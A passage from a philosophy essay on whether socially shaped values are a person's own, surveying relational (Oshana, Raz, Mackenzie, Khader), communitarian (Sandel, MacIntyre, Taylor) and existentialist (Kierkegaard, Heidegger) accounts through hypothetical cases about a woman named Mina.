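*False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) treats state intervention as a separate, tricky question. Someone who thinks a value isn't a woman's own doesn't have to choose between forcing her to change and doing nothing. Khader's 2011 book recommends a deliberative approach. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this approach lets public institutions promote women's flourishing without denying their agency or autonomy.

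We could offer a woman in Vasanti's position a safe room, a small loan and a lawyer without first deciding whether her resignation is really her own. If she takes the room, we will have good reason to think that she put up with the violence because she had nowhere else to go. If she stays with her husband, we still won't know why, but we can ask her in private.

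## Relational theories and the social conditions of autonomy

Some philosophers think that having a safe room to go to would make a woman in Vasanti's position more autonomous, even if she never used it and her thinking stayed the same. On their view, autonomy depends partly on a person's circumstances, so changing her attitudes could never be enough to make her autonomous. These philosophers call their theories relational, as do many who reject this view.

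### What "relational" means

The weakest relational claim is that other people make us who we are. Annette Baier describes people as "second persons", because each of us is an heir to others "who formed and cared for them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Mina learned to talk, keep promises and say what she wanted from people who could already do these things. Feminists used this point to criticize the ideal of the self-made man. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader repeats their observation that such a man can think all day only because somebody else once changed his nappies and now makes his dinner. In *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, Baumann (2008) points out that most theorists now accept this claim, and that even Frankfurt's theory, which doesn't mention social conditions, is compatible with it.

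Causal theories make the stronger claim that relationships produce or damage the abilities that autonomy requires. A teacher who takes a girl's questions seriously may help her learn to reflect, and a father who mocks them may stop her from learning to. But on these theories autonomy itself consists only in the person's abilities and attitudes, so two women who think equally well and hold their values in the same way are equally autonomous, wherever they live.

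In constitutive theories, by contrast, social conditions are part of autonomy itself and belong in its definition. Khader illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Marina Oshana. Two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but only one of them lives in a society that would let her leave. Unlike a causal theorist, a constitutive theorist can say that this woman is more autonomous. Constitutive theories can therefore distinguish people who have the same attitudes and the same pasts, whereas historical theories distinguish people with the same attitudes only when their pasts differ.

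This distinction is independent of the one between procedural and substantive theories. Marilyn Friedman's theory is procedural and causal, since it requires reflection and treats relationships as helping or hindering that reflection. A version that also required a good range of options, but still let a person value anything, would be procedural and constitutive. A theory that requires self-respect is weakly substantive. It is also causal if it treats a humiliating upbringing only as something that tends to destroy self-respect, and constitutive if it also requires that other people treat the person with respect.

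Philosophers disagree about which theories of autonomy count as constitutive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes strong substantive theories because they require a person's preferences to match something outside her mind, such as what is morally right. It also includes Westlund's theory, on which a person must hold herself answerable to others. Khader includes neither, because a ban on servile values restricts what a woman may think, and Westlund requires a woman to be disposed to answer questions but doesn't require anyone to ask them. Khader's narrower usage is clearer because it isolates the question of whether a woman's surroundings can affect her autonomy without affecting her mind.

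### Oshana on power over one's own life

Oshana gives the most detailed constitutive theory. She holds that autonomous people have actual power and authority over matters central to their lives. Her theory is about a person's life over time, not a single desire, so she can allow that a slave is autonomous about which songs he sings while denying that he is an autonomous person.

Oshana's psychological conditions for autonomy require a person to be able to reason and understand herself, and to regard herself as worthy of directing her own life. According to Baumann, Oshana adds three social conditions.

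- Regulative control: she can manage key parts of her life even against people or institutions that try to coerce her.
- Adequate options: she has a relevant range of choices, at least one of which is not a way of giving up her autonomy.
- Substantive independence: she has enough material and psychological resources, can pursue goals that differ from those of people with authority over her without reprisals severe enough to deter her, and does not have to take responsibility for other people's needs unless some particular role makes that reasonable.

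Oshana gives the example of a woman living under the Taliban. The woman is not allowed to support herself, has no legal custody of her children and no say in their schooling, and can travel only with permission and a male relative. Oshana says she is not autonomous even if she endorses all this. She says the same of Thomas Hill's deferential wife, who lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Conversely, a newly released prisoner who longs to go back to prison can be autonomous for as long as he stays out.

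Oshana is surely right that people do not gain power over their situation by approving of it. A contented slave still has a master who could sell him without asking. Theories based only on endorsement have trouble explaining what the slave lacks, because they refer only to his state of mind.

But Oshana's theory is not an account of when a value is someone's own. Baumann compares two people who both have a strong urge to compete. Peter feels alienated from his, and Hanna is happy with hers. If Hanna lives among people who would never let her give hers up, while Peter has all the independence Oshana requires, then Peter may be autonomous and Hanna is not. That could be the right verdict on who controls their own life, but it would be backwards as a verdict on whose competitiveness is their own. Oshana does not offer it as an answer to that second question. She asks people only to acknowledge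 the main features of their identities, including those they feel alienated from.

Her condition about other people's needs is also hard to apply to Mina, because it depends on whether being the eldest child is a role that makes it reasonable to expect Mina to look after her parents. Mina's town thinks it is. If we simply accept the town's view, a community can justify almost any demand by inventing a role to go with it. Otherwise, we have to decide what grown children owe their parents before we can say whether Mina is autonomous.

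Baumann objects that Oshana's theory is too static. Suppose a woman loses her job and with it the resources she needs for independence, but she finds a way to support herself and refuses to let her relatives take over her decisions. On Oshana's theory, she lacks autonomy until her circumstances improve, though she seems to be showing a great deal of it. Oshana could reply that the woman is trying to win back control because she has lost it. The woman seems both to have little control over her circumstances and to be governing herself very well.

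### Raz on adequate options

Joseph Raz imagines a woman on a desert island whom a wild animal constantly hunts. Nobody is oppressing her and there may be nothing wrong with her mind, but Raz denies that she is autonomous, because almost everything she does is an attempt to stay alive. Giving her more trees to climb wouldn't help, because Raz thinks autonomy requires a range of significant options.

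In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, Catriona Mackenzie explains that Raz thinks of options as ways of life, such as following a profession, raising children or belonging to a church. These ways of life depend on social practices with rules and shared meanings, and people acquire the skills for them by growing up in a culture. A norm can therefore create an option as well as remove one. In Mina's town, the eldest child who stays has a recognized place, with duties and honours. In a town without that norm, Mina could still look after her parents, but she couldn't have the life her neighbours admire. But if that life is the only one her town offers eldest children, none of them has adequate options, even those who would have chosen it anyway.

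Relational theorists disagree about how good a person's alternatives have to be. Khader notes that if autonomy required only the possibility of acting in more than one way, two options would always be enough, however bad they were. In recent work, Natalie Stoljar goes much further and requires that people be able to break oppressive norms without loss. That seems too strict, because people usually enforce norms at least with gossip and disapproval, and a woman can defy her neighbours' gossip autonomously. Oshana's standard, under which reprisals undermine autonomy when they are severe enough to deter, is better. To apply it to Mina, though, we have to ask whether reprisals would deter her from leaving if she wanted to, because they don't deter a woman who wants to stay.

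Raz's example also suggests that having options is different from owning one's values. Suppose the hunted woman has a daughter at home and thinks of her whenever she can rest. She can do nothing for her daughter, but her love is as much her own as it was before the shipwreck.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie thinks philosophers talk past one another because they treat autonomy as a single thing. She distinguishes three dimensions.

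- Self-determination: having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out important choices about what to value, who to be and what to do.
- Self-governance: having the skills and capacities to make choices that express or fit one's practical identity, the sense of who one is and what one is committed to.
- Self-authorization: regarding oneself as having the authority to direct one's life and define one's own values.

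Mackenzie sympathizes with Oshana's view that people cannot run their own lives when others control them. But she thinks Oshana is wrong to make social conditions a requirement of self-governance, because some people under severe constraint still make plans and keep commitments that are clearly their own. Mackenzie therefore treats Oshana's conditions, and Raz's, as conditions of self-determination.

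This scheme treats authenticity as part of self-governance, and Mackenzie favours Christman's non-alienation test for it. Self-determination concerns whether a person can live by her values, and self-authorization concerns whether she thinks she is entitled to speak for them. The physician's wife in Benson's example lacks self-authorization, but her love of painting can still be her own.

Mackenzie also holds that the three dimensions affect one another. A girl who knows she will never be able to leave may never want to, and may never practise the skills she would need to question staying. This is a good reason to examine her values more carefully. But Mackenzie's claim is causal, so it does not support the view that a lack of options by definition makes a value less her own.

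The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person needs all three dimensions to be fully autonomous. Mackenzie answers partly that it depends on why we are asking, since different contexts can call for different thresholds. A surgeon seeking a patient's consent has to know whether the patient understands the operation and can decide. A government planning where to build schools has more reason to ask what its citizens will be able to do with their lives.

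### Does autonomy become an ideal of good relationships?

In 2004 Christman objected that constitutive theories turn autonomy into an ideal of good social relations. Baumann explains that the argument starts from how political theorists use the concept, which is to determine who is a subject of justice and what such people's basic interests are. If autonomy requires people to live as equals, those who prefer hierarchy do not qualify. Theorists who accept this requirement will then have dismissed the views of a wife who thinks her husband should decide everything before she can defend them.

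Oshana's defenders can answer that her account sets conditions on people's circumstances rather than their values. The wife may believe in obedience and still be autonomous, as long as she has the power to stop obeying. This answer helps, but some ways of life involve giving up that power. On Oshana's account, a nun who believes in taking irrevocable vows of obedience can be autonomous only until she takes them, yet few people would say that her faith then stops being her own.

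Critics also question whether Christman's theory is neutral. He holds that people do not reflect properly if they have had no education at all or if others systematically punished them for being curious. John Santiago argues that this in effect requires a decent social position. But these conditions matter to Christman because of their effect on a person's thinking. A woman who came through such a childhood still able to reflect well could pass his test, even if she had no power over her own life and therefore failed Oshana's.

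Oshana's most forceful reply is that if a slave can be autonomous, autonomy is hardly worth wanting. Christman can answer that a slave's views about his own life deserve respect even though he has no power to act on them, and that this is one reason slavery wrongs him. Christman treats people's options as a matter of justice. As Mackenzie reports, he thinks a just society must guarantee everyone basic rights and capabilities because these make autonomy possible. Christman can therefore condemn slavery without showing that it makes the slave's values less his own.

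### Khader on self-harm and paternalism

Khader argues that constitutive theories harm the people they are supposed to help. Feminists want the concept of autonomy to provide an ideal of character that helps women resist oppression, and to set limits on paternalism. Khader thinks constitutive theories serve both purposes badly.

The argument about character uses the example of Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. She straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and takes care to seem agreeable, because otherwise clients and colleagues may think her hostile or less competent. This helps her get better cases and higher pay, but also helps sustain the expectation. According to Khader, if autonomy means living as an equal, Lydia follows the ideal by behaving as if nobody expected these things of her, and she will be penalised for it. If autonomy means having whatever opportunities bring success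 where she works, she follows the ideal by continuing to straighten her hair.

This part of the case is not very convincing. A theory of what autonomy requires can imply that someone lacks it without implying that she should act as if she had it, just as a doctor can tell a man that his leg is broken without advising him to run. Oshana could say that Lydia lacks full control of her working life and leave her to decide what to do about it. Khader replies that a theory that lists only social conditions offers no guidance about character, and that we already have the word "opportunity" for what Lydia lacks. That is a reasonable complaint about terminology, but it does not show that the theory implies she should harm herself.

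The argument about paternalism is stronger. We usually object to forcing adults to do things for their own good because it violates their autonomy. If oppressed people have less autonomy by definition, this objection protects them less than it protects the people who oppress them. Under constitutive theories, one could also claim that coercing a woman increases her autonomy if it leaves her with better options.

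In the shorter essay, Khader considers a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose. She may dream of a career, but there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. Officials who prevent the wedding could say they have made her more autonomous, even though she objects and they have taken away her best chance of escaping poverty. They may also miss the reason girls are leaving school, which might be violence in the classroom.

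Oshana accepts some paternalism and writes that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a person's autonomy. Other constitutive theorists try to avoid paternalism. Stoljar says women need the opportunity to defy oppressive norms, but nobody has to make them take it. Khader answers that coercion is sometimes the best way to create an opportunity. Clare Chambers, for example, argues that a ban on breast implants may be the best way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts. Mackenzie holds that rationality, rather than autonomy in all its dimensions, entitles people to freedom from coercion. Khader finds this ad hoc and asks why self-governance should take priority over self-determination if both are parts of autonomy.

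Mackenzie could first point out that the officials also reduce the girl's self-determination. She already had little say over her life, and they have now made one of her few important decisions for her. Her lack of options is a good reason to give her more, for example by making the school safe and helping her find paid work, but it doesn't show that she has misjudged the options she has or that the values behind her choice belong to someone else. This removes the argument that people with few options have less to lose when others decide for them, though it doesn't rule out paternalism in every case.

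The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Daventry (2021) and Stoljar (2024) for the view that saying an oppressed woman lacks autonomy need not be disrespectful. They seem right if the speaker means only that others have left her no way out, but the claim is more likely to be an insult if the speaker means that she doesn't know her own mind. As Khader points out, people usually take a claim about someone's autonomy to be about how well she can think, so they may hear the insult even when the speaker is describing her circumstances. It would be safer to say which we mean.

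### Mina with and without a way out

Suppose the Mina who endorses her duty to stay has a passport, enough money for the fare and a room arranged abroad. Her family would be sad if she went, but they wouldn't cut her off. She has thought about that duty, stands by it and turns down the job. She controls this part of her life, and the value she acts on is her own.

Now suppose that women in Mina's country need their father's permission to travel, and that her father has privately told the ministry he will never give it. Mina doesn't know this. She compares the two lives as carefully as before and writes the same letter for the same reasons. On Oshana's theory she lacks autonomy, because her father controls whether she can leave. But what she values and why she values it haven't changed, so her duty is as much her own as in the first case. If she later finds out what he did, she may be furious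 with him and still want to stay.

Her cousin Teo has the opposite problem. He has savings and a job offer, and his parents would happily drive him to the airport. He stays because he would feel guilty about leaving, and he despises that guilt. He has a real option to leave, but the norm that keeps him at home is not his own.

Mina's case is harder to judge if she has always known about the travel rule and has never met a woman whose father gave permission. In this version, she stopped looking at maps when she was twelve, and she now sincerely says that the eldest child ought to stay. The rule may have shaped what she values, or she may have valued looking after her parents all along. If the government abolished the rule, she would immediately have more control over her life, but we would know no more about whether her sense of duty was her own. We might learn more over the following year,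 once her friends had begun to travel and she had to decide whether to go with them.

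## Communitarian arguments that shared norms constitute the self

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask whether the travel rule made Mina, who stopped looking at maps at twelve, value staying or whether she would have valued it anyway. The question treats her and the norms she grew up with as separate things, as if the norms could distort a self that existed before them. On their view, there was no such earlier self, because being the eldest child of this family in this town is part of what makes Mina who she is.

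Critics called these philosophers communitarians, and the label is still used. The best known, Michael Sandel, Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor, never adopted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism*, MacIntyre says he has never been a communitarian, Taylor calls himself a liberal, and Sandel prefers "republican".

### Sandel and the unencumbered self

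Sandel developed his view in the early 1980s as a criticism of John Rawls. To work out what justice requires, Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it or their own idea of a good life. Sandel argues that this "original position" makes sense only if a person is an "unencumbered self", who exists prior to her aims and can stand back from all of them. In a passage that the Mises Institute quotes, he says that on this picture there is always a distinction between "the values I have and the person I am". An unencumbered self could have no constitutive ends, meaning commitments so central that giving them up would call into question who she is.

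Sandel thinks real people do have such ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* points out that nobody chooses to love their parents or to care about the neighbourhood they grew up in, and that it is hard to see why anyone ought to have chosen to. On Sandel's account, when Mina deliberates, she is largely finding out what she is already committed to. She asks who she is, and the answer is that she is an eldest child, which gives her a reason to stay.

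Barman and Panda (2025), in *Reassessing the Self*, reply that Sandel confuses the original position with Rawls's account of the person. Rawls can ask people to ignore their values while they choose fair rules, without claiming that they could exist without any, just as a juror can set aside her opinion of the defendant's religion while still holding it.

Even if Rawls did believe in an unencumbered self, a test of whether a person's values are their own doesn't need to assume one. Christman's test doesn't, and Meyers rejects the idea of such a self as firmly as Sandel does.

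### MacIntyre and Taylor on what reflection depends on

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) argues that people approach every moral question with a social identity. Each of us is somebody's son or daughter, a citizen of some city, a member of some profession or tribe, and inherits debts and obligations from all of these. He calls this inheritance "my moral starting point". He also thinks we can understand what people do only as part of a story. A man digging in his garden may be taking exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife, and we need to know something about his life and marriage to say which. On this view, Mina's story began before she was born, in the history of her family and town.

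Taylor reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how people evaluate their own desires. Someone choosing between tea and coffee only has to notice which she would like more. Taylor calls it strong evaluation when someone judges a desire as worthy or unworthy by a standard that doesn't depend on what she wants. For example, if Mina thinks it would be selfish to leave, wanting to leave more wouldn't make it unselfish.

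Such standards cannot come from choice alone. In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, Taylor (1991) remarks that a person cannot just decide that wiggling her toes in warm mud is the most significant thing she could do. Having exactly 3,732 hairs on her head is not an important fact about her either, even if nobody else has that number. Things matter only against a background that Taylor calls a horizon of significance. City Journal's *Charles Taylor at 90* summarizes his argument that if every option became valuable just because someone chose it, the choice itself would become insignificant. A dilemma like Mina's would also be easy to escape, since she could choose to stop caring about one side of it.

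In Bull's account in *Slavery and the Multiple Self*, Taylor's argument that the self depends on society starts from the claim that "we are selves only in that certain things matter for us". To work out what matters to her, a person has to interpret herself in a language, and she learns languages from other people. Taylor adds that we keep working out who we are in dialogue with the people close to us, and sometimes in a struggle against what they want us to be. This dialogue can continue for years after one of them has died.

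### The argument in steps

Together, these views suggest an argument against treating shared norms as impositions.

1. To reflect on a norm, a person needs standards.
2. Her standards come from a language and practices that she shares with others.
3. So she cannot assess all her norms from outside.
4. So the norms that make up her identity are her own, although she never chose them.

Step 1 is hard to deny. Taylor says that it would be impossible to argue about right and wrong with someone who accepted no moral demands, and Henderson, in *Horizons of Significance*, explains that this is because reasoning starts from shared assumptions. But even if Mina needs standards that don't depend on her own choice, they don't have to be her town's. Taylor's horizons include nature, the call of God and the needs of other human beings. If her father can no longer climb the stairs, that is a reason to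 help him in any town, whatever the neighbours expect of eldest children.

Step 2 is right about where standards come from, but their origin doesn't limit what people can do with them. Mina learned the word "fair" when her parents divided a cake, and she can use it to ask why her brother is free to leave. She can also read novels about daughters who left, written in her language by people outside her town.

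Step 3 is true only if "all" means "all at once", because Mina can question any one of her norms while relying on the rest. Will Kymlicka, a liberal philosopher, bases his reply to the communitarians on this point. He accepts that a culture supplies the range of lives its members can see as worth living, and that they did not choose it. But he insists that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, Mina might judge her duty by her idea of fairness this year, then revise that idea next year after seeing how another family manages.

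Kymlicka (1988), in *Liberalism and Communitarianism*, rejects the idea that choosing is valuable for its own sake, which would imply that we should decide afresh each morning what sort of person to be. A woman who has made twenty choices about whom to marry isn't leading a better life than one who never had a reason to reconsider her first. He adds that when he writes a book, he wants to say something worth saying, and his freedom is valuable because it lets him say it. Mina likewise stays to look after her parents, not to exercise her autonomy. This agrees with much of what Sandel says about how commitments feel to the person who has them. Kymlicka adds only that Mina must be able to reconsider hers if something seems wrong.

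Communitarians can answer that some attachments are too deep for that. The encyclopedia suggests a person's love for her mother as one example. Another is being Inuit, since an anthropologist might say that nobody can suddenly decide to stop being Inuit. Taylor thinks that someone who lost such a commitment could become so disoriented that she no longer knew where she stood on many things that matter.

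These examples mostly show that people cannot give some things up, not that they cannot examine them. A son may see clearly that his love for a cruel mother harms him, and still love her. An Inuit woman can reject a particular rule about marriage and still be Inuit. A more troubling case would be someone who would break down if she even examined a norm, and so always stops short of doing so. Kymlicka's claim would be false of her, but the norm would not necessarily be her own, because she might keep it only out of fear of breaking down.

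### Being part of someone and having authority for her

Step 4 is right that a person's own values needn't be ones she chose, and Frankfurt and Christman would agree. But it also assumes that if a norm helps make up someone's identity, it must be her own value, and the communitarians' own examples suggest otherwise.

MacIntyre criticizes Americans who deny any responsibility for the effects of slavery because they never owned slaves. He also criticizes a young German who thinks that what the Nazis did has no bearing on his relationships with Jews today because he was born after 1945. MacIntyre thinks the German is wrong to cut himself off from this history, but a German who accepts it as part of who he is may still detest everything the Nazis valued. MacIntyre himself observes that "rebellion against my identity is always one possible mode of expressing it".

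Mina's cousin Teo fits this description. He can't tell the story of his life without mentioning the rule that the eldest stays, since he has resented it for ten years and turned down two jobs because of it. The rule is part of who he is even though it isn't one of his values.

A norm can be a person's own value and still be a bad guide. Sandel finds something admirable in Robert E. Lee, who opposed secession but resigned from the United States Army because he could not fight against Virginia. Lee's loyalty was surely his own, and we can understand why it moved him without thinking he was right to fight for the Confederacy. If a friend asks Mina why the eldest should stay and she answers that this is how her family raised her, she has explained why the duty matters to her but has not yet given a reason to think it should.

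The argument works better in the case of the hypnotist who implants a sense of duty in Mina overnight. That duty has no place in the story of her life before that night, so MacIntyre can object to it more easily than Frankfurt can. But by the same reasoning, the lessons of a closed sect like the one Silas grew up in count as his own too easily, since they have been part of his story from the beginning.

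### Communities people find and communities they choose

Friedman (1989), in *Feminism and modern friendship*, accepts that selves are social but objects to the communities communitarians usually cite, mostly families, neighbourhoods and nations. Many of these have exploited women or excluded people who did not fit in. If a girl's family taught her to serve her brothers, that teaching helped form her, but it gives the family no moral authority over her.

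Friedman also points out that adults find communities of choice, such as friendships, political groups and trade unions, which can change a person's identity as much as her family shaped it. A woman who feels out of place in her village may move to a city, meet others who felt the same, and find words for what was wrong. She still relies on other people to understand herself, but they no longer have to be the people she grew up with.

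However, having more communities to choose from gives a person more ways to get what she already wants, but it may not improve her judgment about what is worth wanting, and some adults choose to join cults. Friedman's point is most useful as a reply to step 2. If standards can come from several communities, a person can use what she learned in one to question another, and the norms of her birthplace no longer have a special status as her own.

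### Reform from within

Communitarians don't have to defend whatever a community does. MacIntyre says that a person has to start from the moral particulars of her family and city but doesn't have to accept their limits. He thinks the search for what is good consists in moving beyond them. Taylor writes that people in older societies were often locked into a role from which it was almost unthinkable to deviate, and that very few of us want to go back.

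MacIntyre denies that critics can stand outside every society. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains, he thinks that someone who understands her own society well can expose its inconsistencies and propose improvements that fit its existing ideas. The elders in Mina's town might say that the rule exists because old people deserve care from someone who loves them. Mina could reply that it often gives them a resentful eldest son, even when a devoted younger daughter lives nearby. She would be criticizing the custom by a standard the elders already accept.

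This method works less well when a tradition is cruel and consistent. Michael Walzer, another philosopher whom critics call a communitarian, suggested that a caste society might be just by its own standards if its members shared an integrated, hierarchical understanding of social life. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many Indian thinkers regard caste as an unfortunate legacy to overcome. Their disagreement shows that an outsider can easily mistake the view of a society's most powerful members for everyone's. Elizabeth Frazer similarly argues that people often use the word "community" to justify hierarchy and dismiss conflict. Even if every member of a society accepted the hierarchy, a reformer could still borrow standards from elsewhere. MacIntyre allows for this in his later work, arguing that a tradition can fail by its own standards and that its members may then find a better answer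 in a rival one.

### Inherited identities that conflict

Many people inherit more than one set of norms. Suppose that Mina's mother comes from a valley where the youngest child stays and the eldest goes out to earn. Mina spent her summers there and loved it. She is an eldest child, so the valley's norms require her to leave, while the other norms she inherited require her to stay.

Sandel calls a person who belongs to several communities at once a "multiply situated self", and *Multiply-Situated Self and the Role of Community* uses the term to rethink identity in modern societies. Sandel thinks a good citizen today needs to be able to decide how to act when these communities' claims conflict, and to live with the tension.

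That is sensible advice, but it concedes that if both norms help make Mina who she is, asking who she is will not tell her which one to follow. She has to ask which is fairer, what her parents need, or which life she could bear. Someone raised in only one tradition can ask the same questions, though she has less occasion to.

### What the other tests can take from this view

Christman's historical test accommodates much of the communitarian argument. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he abandons the traditional liberal idea that autonomous people must be able to enter and leave social ties at will. People do not choose to join a gender or race, and some commitments define people so completely that it is unrealistic to require that they be able to reject them. Christman requires only that people not be alienated from their commitments, so a soldier who could never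 bring himself to disobey an order may still hold his code of honour as his own.

A test based on skills is also compatible with the view that people learn from others how to reflect and never finish forming themselves. MacIntyre is closer to Meyers on this point than one might expect. In his *Social structures and their threats to moral agency*, a man called J has learned that a good person performs his assigned duties and keeps out of what doesn't concern him. J schedules trains, and his superiors tell him not to take an interest in what the trains carry. During a war, some of the trains carry Jews to extermination camps. MacIntyre holds J responsible. He thinks people need to see themselves as more than their roles, and need places where others will question what they do in those roles.

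On either test, a norm should not count as a person's own merely because she could not understand herself without it. If it did, the rule Teo hates would be one of his values, and we could not tell the Mina who has thought about her duty from the Mina who defers to her father, since both grew up as eldest children in the same town.

We can ask what the duty now means to the Mina who stopped looking at maps, and her society may offer more than one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that mainland China, Japan and Singapore legally require children to support elderly parents financially, while Korea and Hong Kong rely more on tax breaks and housing benefits that make care at home easier. Mina could satisfy a financial support law from abroad by sending money every month. If she were relieved to learn this, we would have some reason to think that she cares more about her parents' welfare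 than about the rule that the eldest stays. She might instead say that money isn't the point, and that a daughter should be in the kitchen on Sundays.

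## Existentialist accounts of conformity

When Mina says that a daughter should be in the kitchen on Sundays, she is talking about daughters in general. Existentialist philosophers think people often talk this way to avoid admitting that they have a choice. They care less about where Mina got the rule than about whether she treats it as something she has taken on and must answer for, or as a fact that leaves her nothing to decide.

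Existentialists call the first way of living authentic and the second inauthentic. Theorists of autonomy instead call a value authentic when it is a person's own. White (2015), in *Autonomy and Authenticity as Ideals of Agency*, defines autonomy as acting in line with one's practical identity, and authenticity as taking ownership of that identity and responsibility for it. One of his examples is Stevens, an English butler so devoted to his employer's house that he misses his own father's death. Stevens acts as a butler should and wants to, so he may be very autonomous by White's definition. But he may still be inauthentic, if he has never taken responsibility for being that sort of man.

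### Kierkegaard on the public

In *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846), the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard imagines a man who wonders whether he is really a Christian. His wife tells him not to be silly, since he is Danish, the geography book lists Denmark as Lutheran, and he does his work at the office properly. The man may be sincere about his religion, but he has never asked what it would mean for him to live by it. Kierkegaard wants him to become a Christian rather than give up Christianity.

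Kierkegaard put much of the blame for conformity on what he called the public. A congregation or a crowd at a fire consists of particular people, who can later regret what they did. The public, which he thought newspapers had made possible, consists of people at moments when they are nobody in particular. He compared the scandal press to a dog that the public keeps for its amusement. When the dog attacks someone, the readers say that it isn't theirs and that they only subscribe. He called the result levelling, in which people drag down anyone who stands out, though no one in particular does it. If Mina asked her neighbours whether they would mind her leaving, each might say that they personally wouldn't mind, but that people would talk.

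A person can also hold a value badly without following a crowd. Furtak (2003), in *The Virtues of Authenticity*, discusses the young man known as "A" in Kierkegaard's *Either/Or*, who once longed for something outside himself and now longs only for the longing itself. Similarly, Mina might come to love feeling like a devoted daughter and be irritated when her father has a bad night and needs her.

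### Heidegger on what one does

Martin Heidegger developed Kierkegaard's idea in *Being and Time* (1927). He uses "Dasein" for the kind of being that each of us is, and asks who Dasein is in everyday life. His answer is *das Man*, from the German pronoun for "one", as in "one doesn't do that". English translators usually write "the they", which is misleading because each of us is part of it. Heidegger writes that we enjoy ourselves as one enjoys oneself, and that we even withdraw from the "great mass" as one withdraws from it.

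White's Conformist Carrie and her brother, Hipster Harry, illustrate both halves of this remark. Carrie's favourite music is whatever is in the charts. Harry despises her for it, and follows some of the same magazines and radio stations to make sure he never likes anything too popular. Likewise, Mina would be just as conformist as her neighbours if she left home only because that is what clever people do.

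Heidegger thinks that everyday life revolves around averageness, a shared sense of what is normal, acceptable and worth attempting. People soon make anything exceptional seem familiar, so that what one person struggled to achieve seems like something everybody has always known. If an eldest daughter left Mina's town, the neighbours might quickly decide that she was the restless type and never wonder whether she had understood something they hadn't.

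Living like this also relieves people of responsibility. If Mina asks who decided that the eldest stays, the answer is that no one did. Everyone can appeal to what one does, and nobody has to vouch for it. Heidegger says that people lose their "answerability" in this way, and that they tend to welcome this because it makes life easier. Westlund's deeply deferential wife refers every question about her life to her husband, who could reply, whereas someone who lives as one lives refers such questions to nobody. In a Tolstoy story that White quotes, the dying Ivan Ilyich wonders whether he has lived wrongly, but at once dismisses the thought because he did everything one ought to do.

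### Can anyone do without das Man?

Heidegger also says that das Man belongs to Dasein's "positive constitution", meaning it is a permanent feature of human life. But he contrasts the everyday self with an authentic one, and it is hard to see how anyone could be authentic if nobody can escape das Man. *From Conventionalism to Social Authenticity* (Schmid and Thonhauser, 2017) describes an almost decade-long dispute about this between the American philosophers Frederick Olafson and Hubert Dreyfus.

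Olafson treats das Man as a deformed way of living with other people, and thinks a person has options that don't depend on it. He reads Heidegger as criticizing the conformism of modern mass society, as Kierkegaard did. This reading explains why Heidegger calls das Man a "dictatorship", but it requires rejecting his statement that das Man is part of what we are. Christensen (2013) makes this objection to Olafson and to Jürgen Habermas, who also saw das Man as a corruption.

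Dreyfus takes the statement seriously and reads das Man as the set of shared norms that lets us make sense of anything anyone does. Some people eat with forks and others with chopsticks, but if every diner had a private system, nobody would know how to cut up the food or lay the table. Crowell argues similarly that someone who nails boards together can be trying to be a carpenter only in a public world where others recognize this as what carpenters do. Likewise, Mina's staying at home counts as looking after her parents, rather than failing to move out, partly because people share an idea of what looking after one's parents involves. If so, following shared norms is a condition of doing anything intelligible and cannot be a vice in itself. Dreyfus thinks Heidegger confused this harmless conformity with conformism, in which people use norms to avoid noticing that they have to decide how to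 live.

Dreyfus's point about forks is convincing, but it shows less than he wants. Shared norms may make an action intelligible without being the only standard for judging it. Keller and Weberman, in *Heidegger and the source(s) of intelligibility*, argue that readings like Dreyfus's correct overly individualist ones but wrongly treat everyday practice as the final authority. Thonhauser, in the introduction to the 2017 collection, agrees that the matter at hand can supply standards beyond what is socially acceptable. Suppose the custom in Mina's town is to bring a sick man soup and talk to him for an hour. A visitor who learned this custom as a child can still see that Mina's father is exhausted and wants the visit to end.

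Dreyfus and Olafson's dispute also affects what we say about people who have never questioned a norm. Dreyfus thinks that most everyday life is neither authentic nor inauthentic. A person becomes one or the other only after a crisis, perhaps in adolescence, when the roles on offer stop seeming obvious and she either faces this or throws herself into a role to forget it. Unpractised Mina has had no such crisis, so her sense of duty would be neither. Stephen Mulhall, whose view Charlotte Knowles develops in the collection, replies that this undifferentiated way of living is what Heidegger means by inauthenticity. On his view, everyone starts out inauthentic and has to achieve authenticity.

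Mulhall's reading fits Heidegger's harsh language better, and it is less insulting than it sounds. According to a review of the collection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Heidegger regards falling in with the crowd as our original condition, not a fall from a better one. Knowles adds that authenticity comes in degrees and nobody is ever wholly authentic or inauthentic. But if nearly everyone is largely inauthentic in this sense, a doctor can't use inauthenticity as a reason to override a patient's decision.

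### Taking over a shared norm

Whichever reading is right, Heidegger says that an authentic self is a "modification" of das Man and does not rest on detachment from it. Mina can therefore follow the same norm as her neighbours and hold it differently. She doesn't have to invent an entirely new way of life, which would be impossible if Dreyfus is even partly right.

Knowles explains the difference using the German word *Indifferenz*, which can mean both a lack of distinctions and a lack of care. A housewife who relates to herself only through her role asks what a housewife should do in her situation instead of what she herself should do. She has become indifferent to the fact that she is the one deciding, though she might cook the same dinner even if she recognized this.

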